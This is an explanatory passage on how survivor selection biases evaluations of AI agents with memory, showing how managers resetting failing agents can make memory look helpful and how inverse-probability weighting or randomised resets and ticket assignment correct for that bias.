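Studies of workplace hazards can be distorted by the *healthy-worker survivor effect*. People who fall ill tend to leave the job, so the workers with the longest exposure are the ones who tolerated it best. A dangerous substance can then look harmless or even beneficial.

The same thing happens if managers reset or abandon failing agents. Suppose a company starts 100 agents. Without any resets, by month 6, 60 would have good memories and resolve 80% of their tickets, while 40 would have bad memories and resolve 60%. The average would be 72%, compared with 76% for fresh agents, so memory would lower the resolution rate by 4 points. But in month 5 the managers reset 30 of the 40 bad agents. The 70 remaining old agents resolve 77.1% of their tickets, so memory now seems to raise the rate by 1.1 points.

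This can also affect comparisons between start cohorts. Okubo's basic results assume nobody drops out of the survey. For a fleet, the equivalent assumption is that every agent in a cohort keeps working without a reset while the operator follows the cohort.

Selection can also affect individual notes. In one of Ren and Zhang's systems, the software deleted the stored record of a task whenever the agent ran out of steps. The agent succeeded on 4,614 of the 4,615 attempts where it had a record that passed the check. Without such a record, it succeeded on about 29% of attempts at tasks that required an action. Much of this gap probably exists because records survived mainly on tasks the agent could finish. Ren and Zhang avoid this problem in their main results by comparing whole systems on the same tasks.

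**Inverse-probability weighting** can correct for selection if the operator has good records. Each surviving agent counts as 1/p agents, where p is the probability that an agent with its history would have survived. In the example, all the good agents survive, so each counts once. A bad agent has a 10 in 40 chance, so each of the ten survivors counts four times:

(60 × 80 + 10 × 4 × 60) / (60 + 10 × 4) = 72%

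In practice the operator has to estimate p. For each month, they can fit a model that uses an agent's record, such as its recent success rate and complaints, to predict the probability that the managers will leave it running. The agent's p is the product of these monthly probabilities.

This weighting works only if the record includes everything that both influenced the managers and bears on later performance. If they reset an agent because of a worrying conversation that nobody logged, the weights will be wrong. Every kind of agent must also have some chance of surviving. If the managers had reset all 40 bad agents, no survivors would be left to represent them. Small survival probabilities also make the estimate unstable, because one agent with a 2% chance of surviving counts as 50 agents.

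A stronger remedy is to make the selection random. If the company wants to reset its worst agents, it can leave a randomly chosen quarter of them running. Each agent's probability of survival is then known to be 25%, regardless of what the managers noticed. The customers of the agents left running get worse service, so the company may prefer to save a snapshot of every agent before its reset and test the copies on later tickets. Those copies would lack whatever the agents would have learned if they had kept running. Random resets across the whole fleet also prevent the managers' judgement from affecting which agents run for a long time.

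The company should assign tickets at random too. Supervisors may send the hardest disputes to agents that have done well for months, and the older agents will then fail more often because their work is harder. Weighting for survival won't correct for this difference in difficulty.
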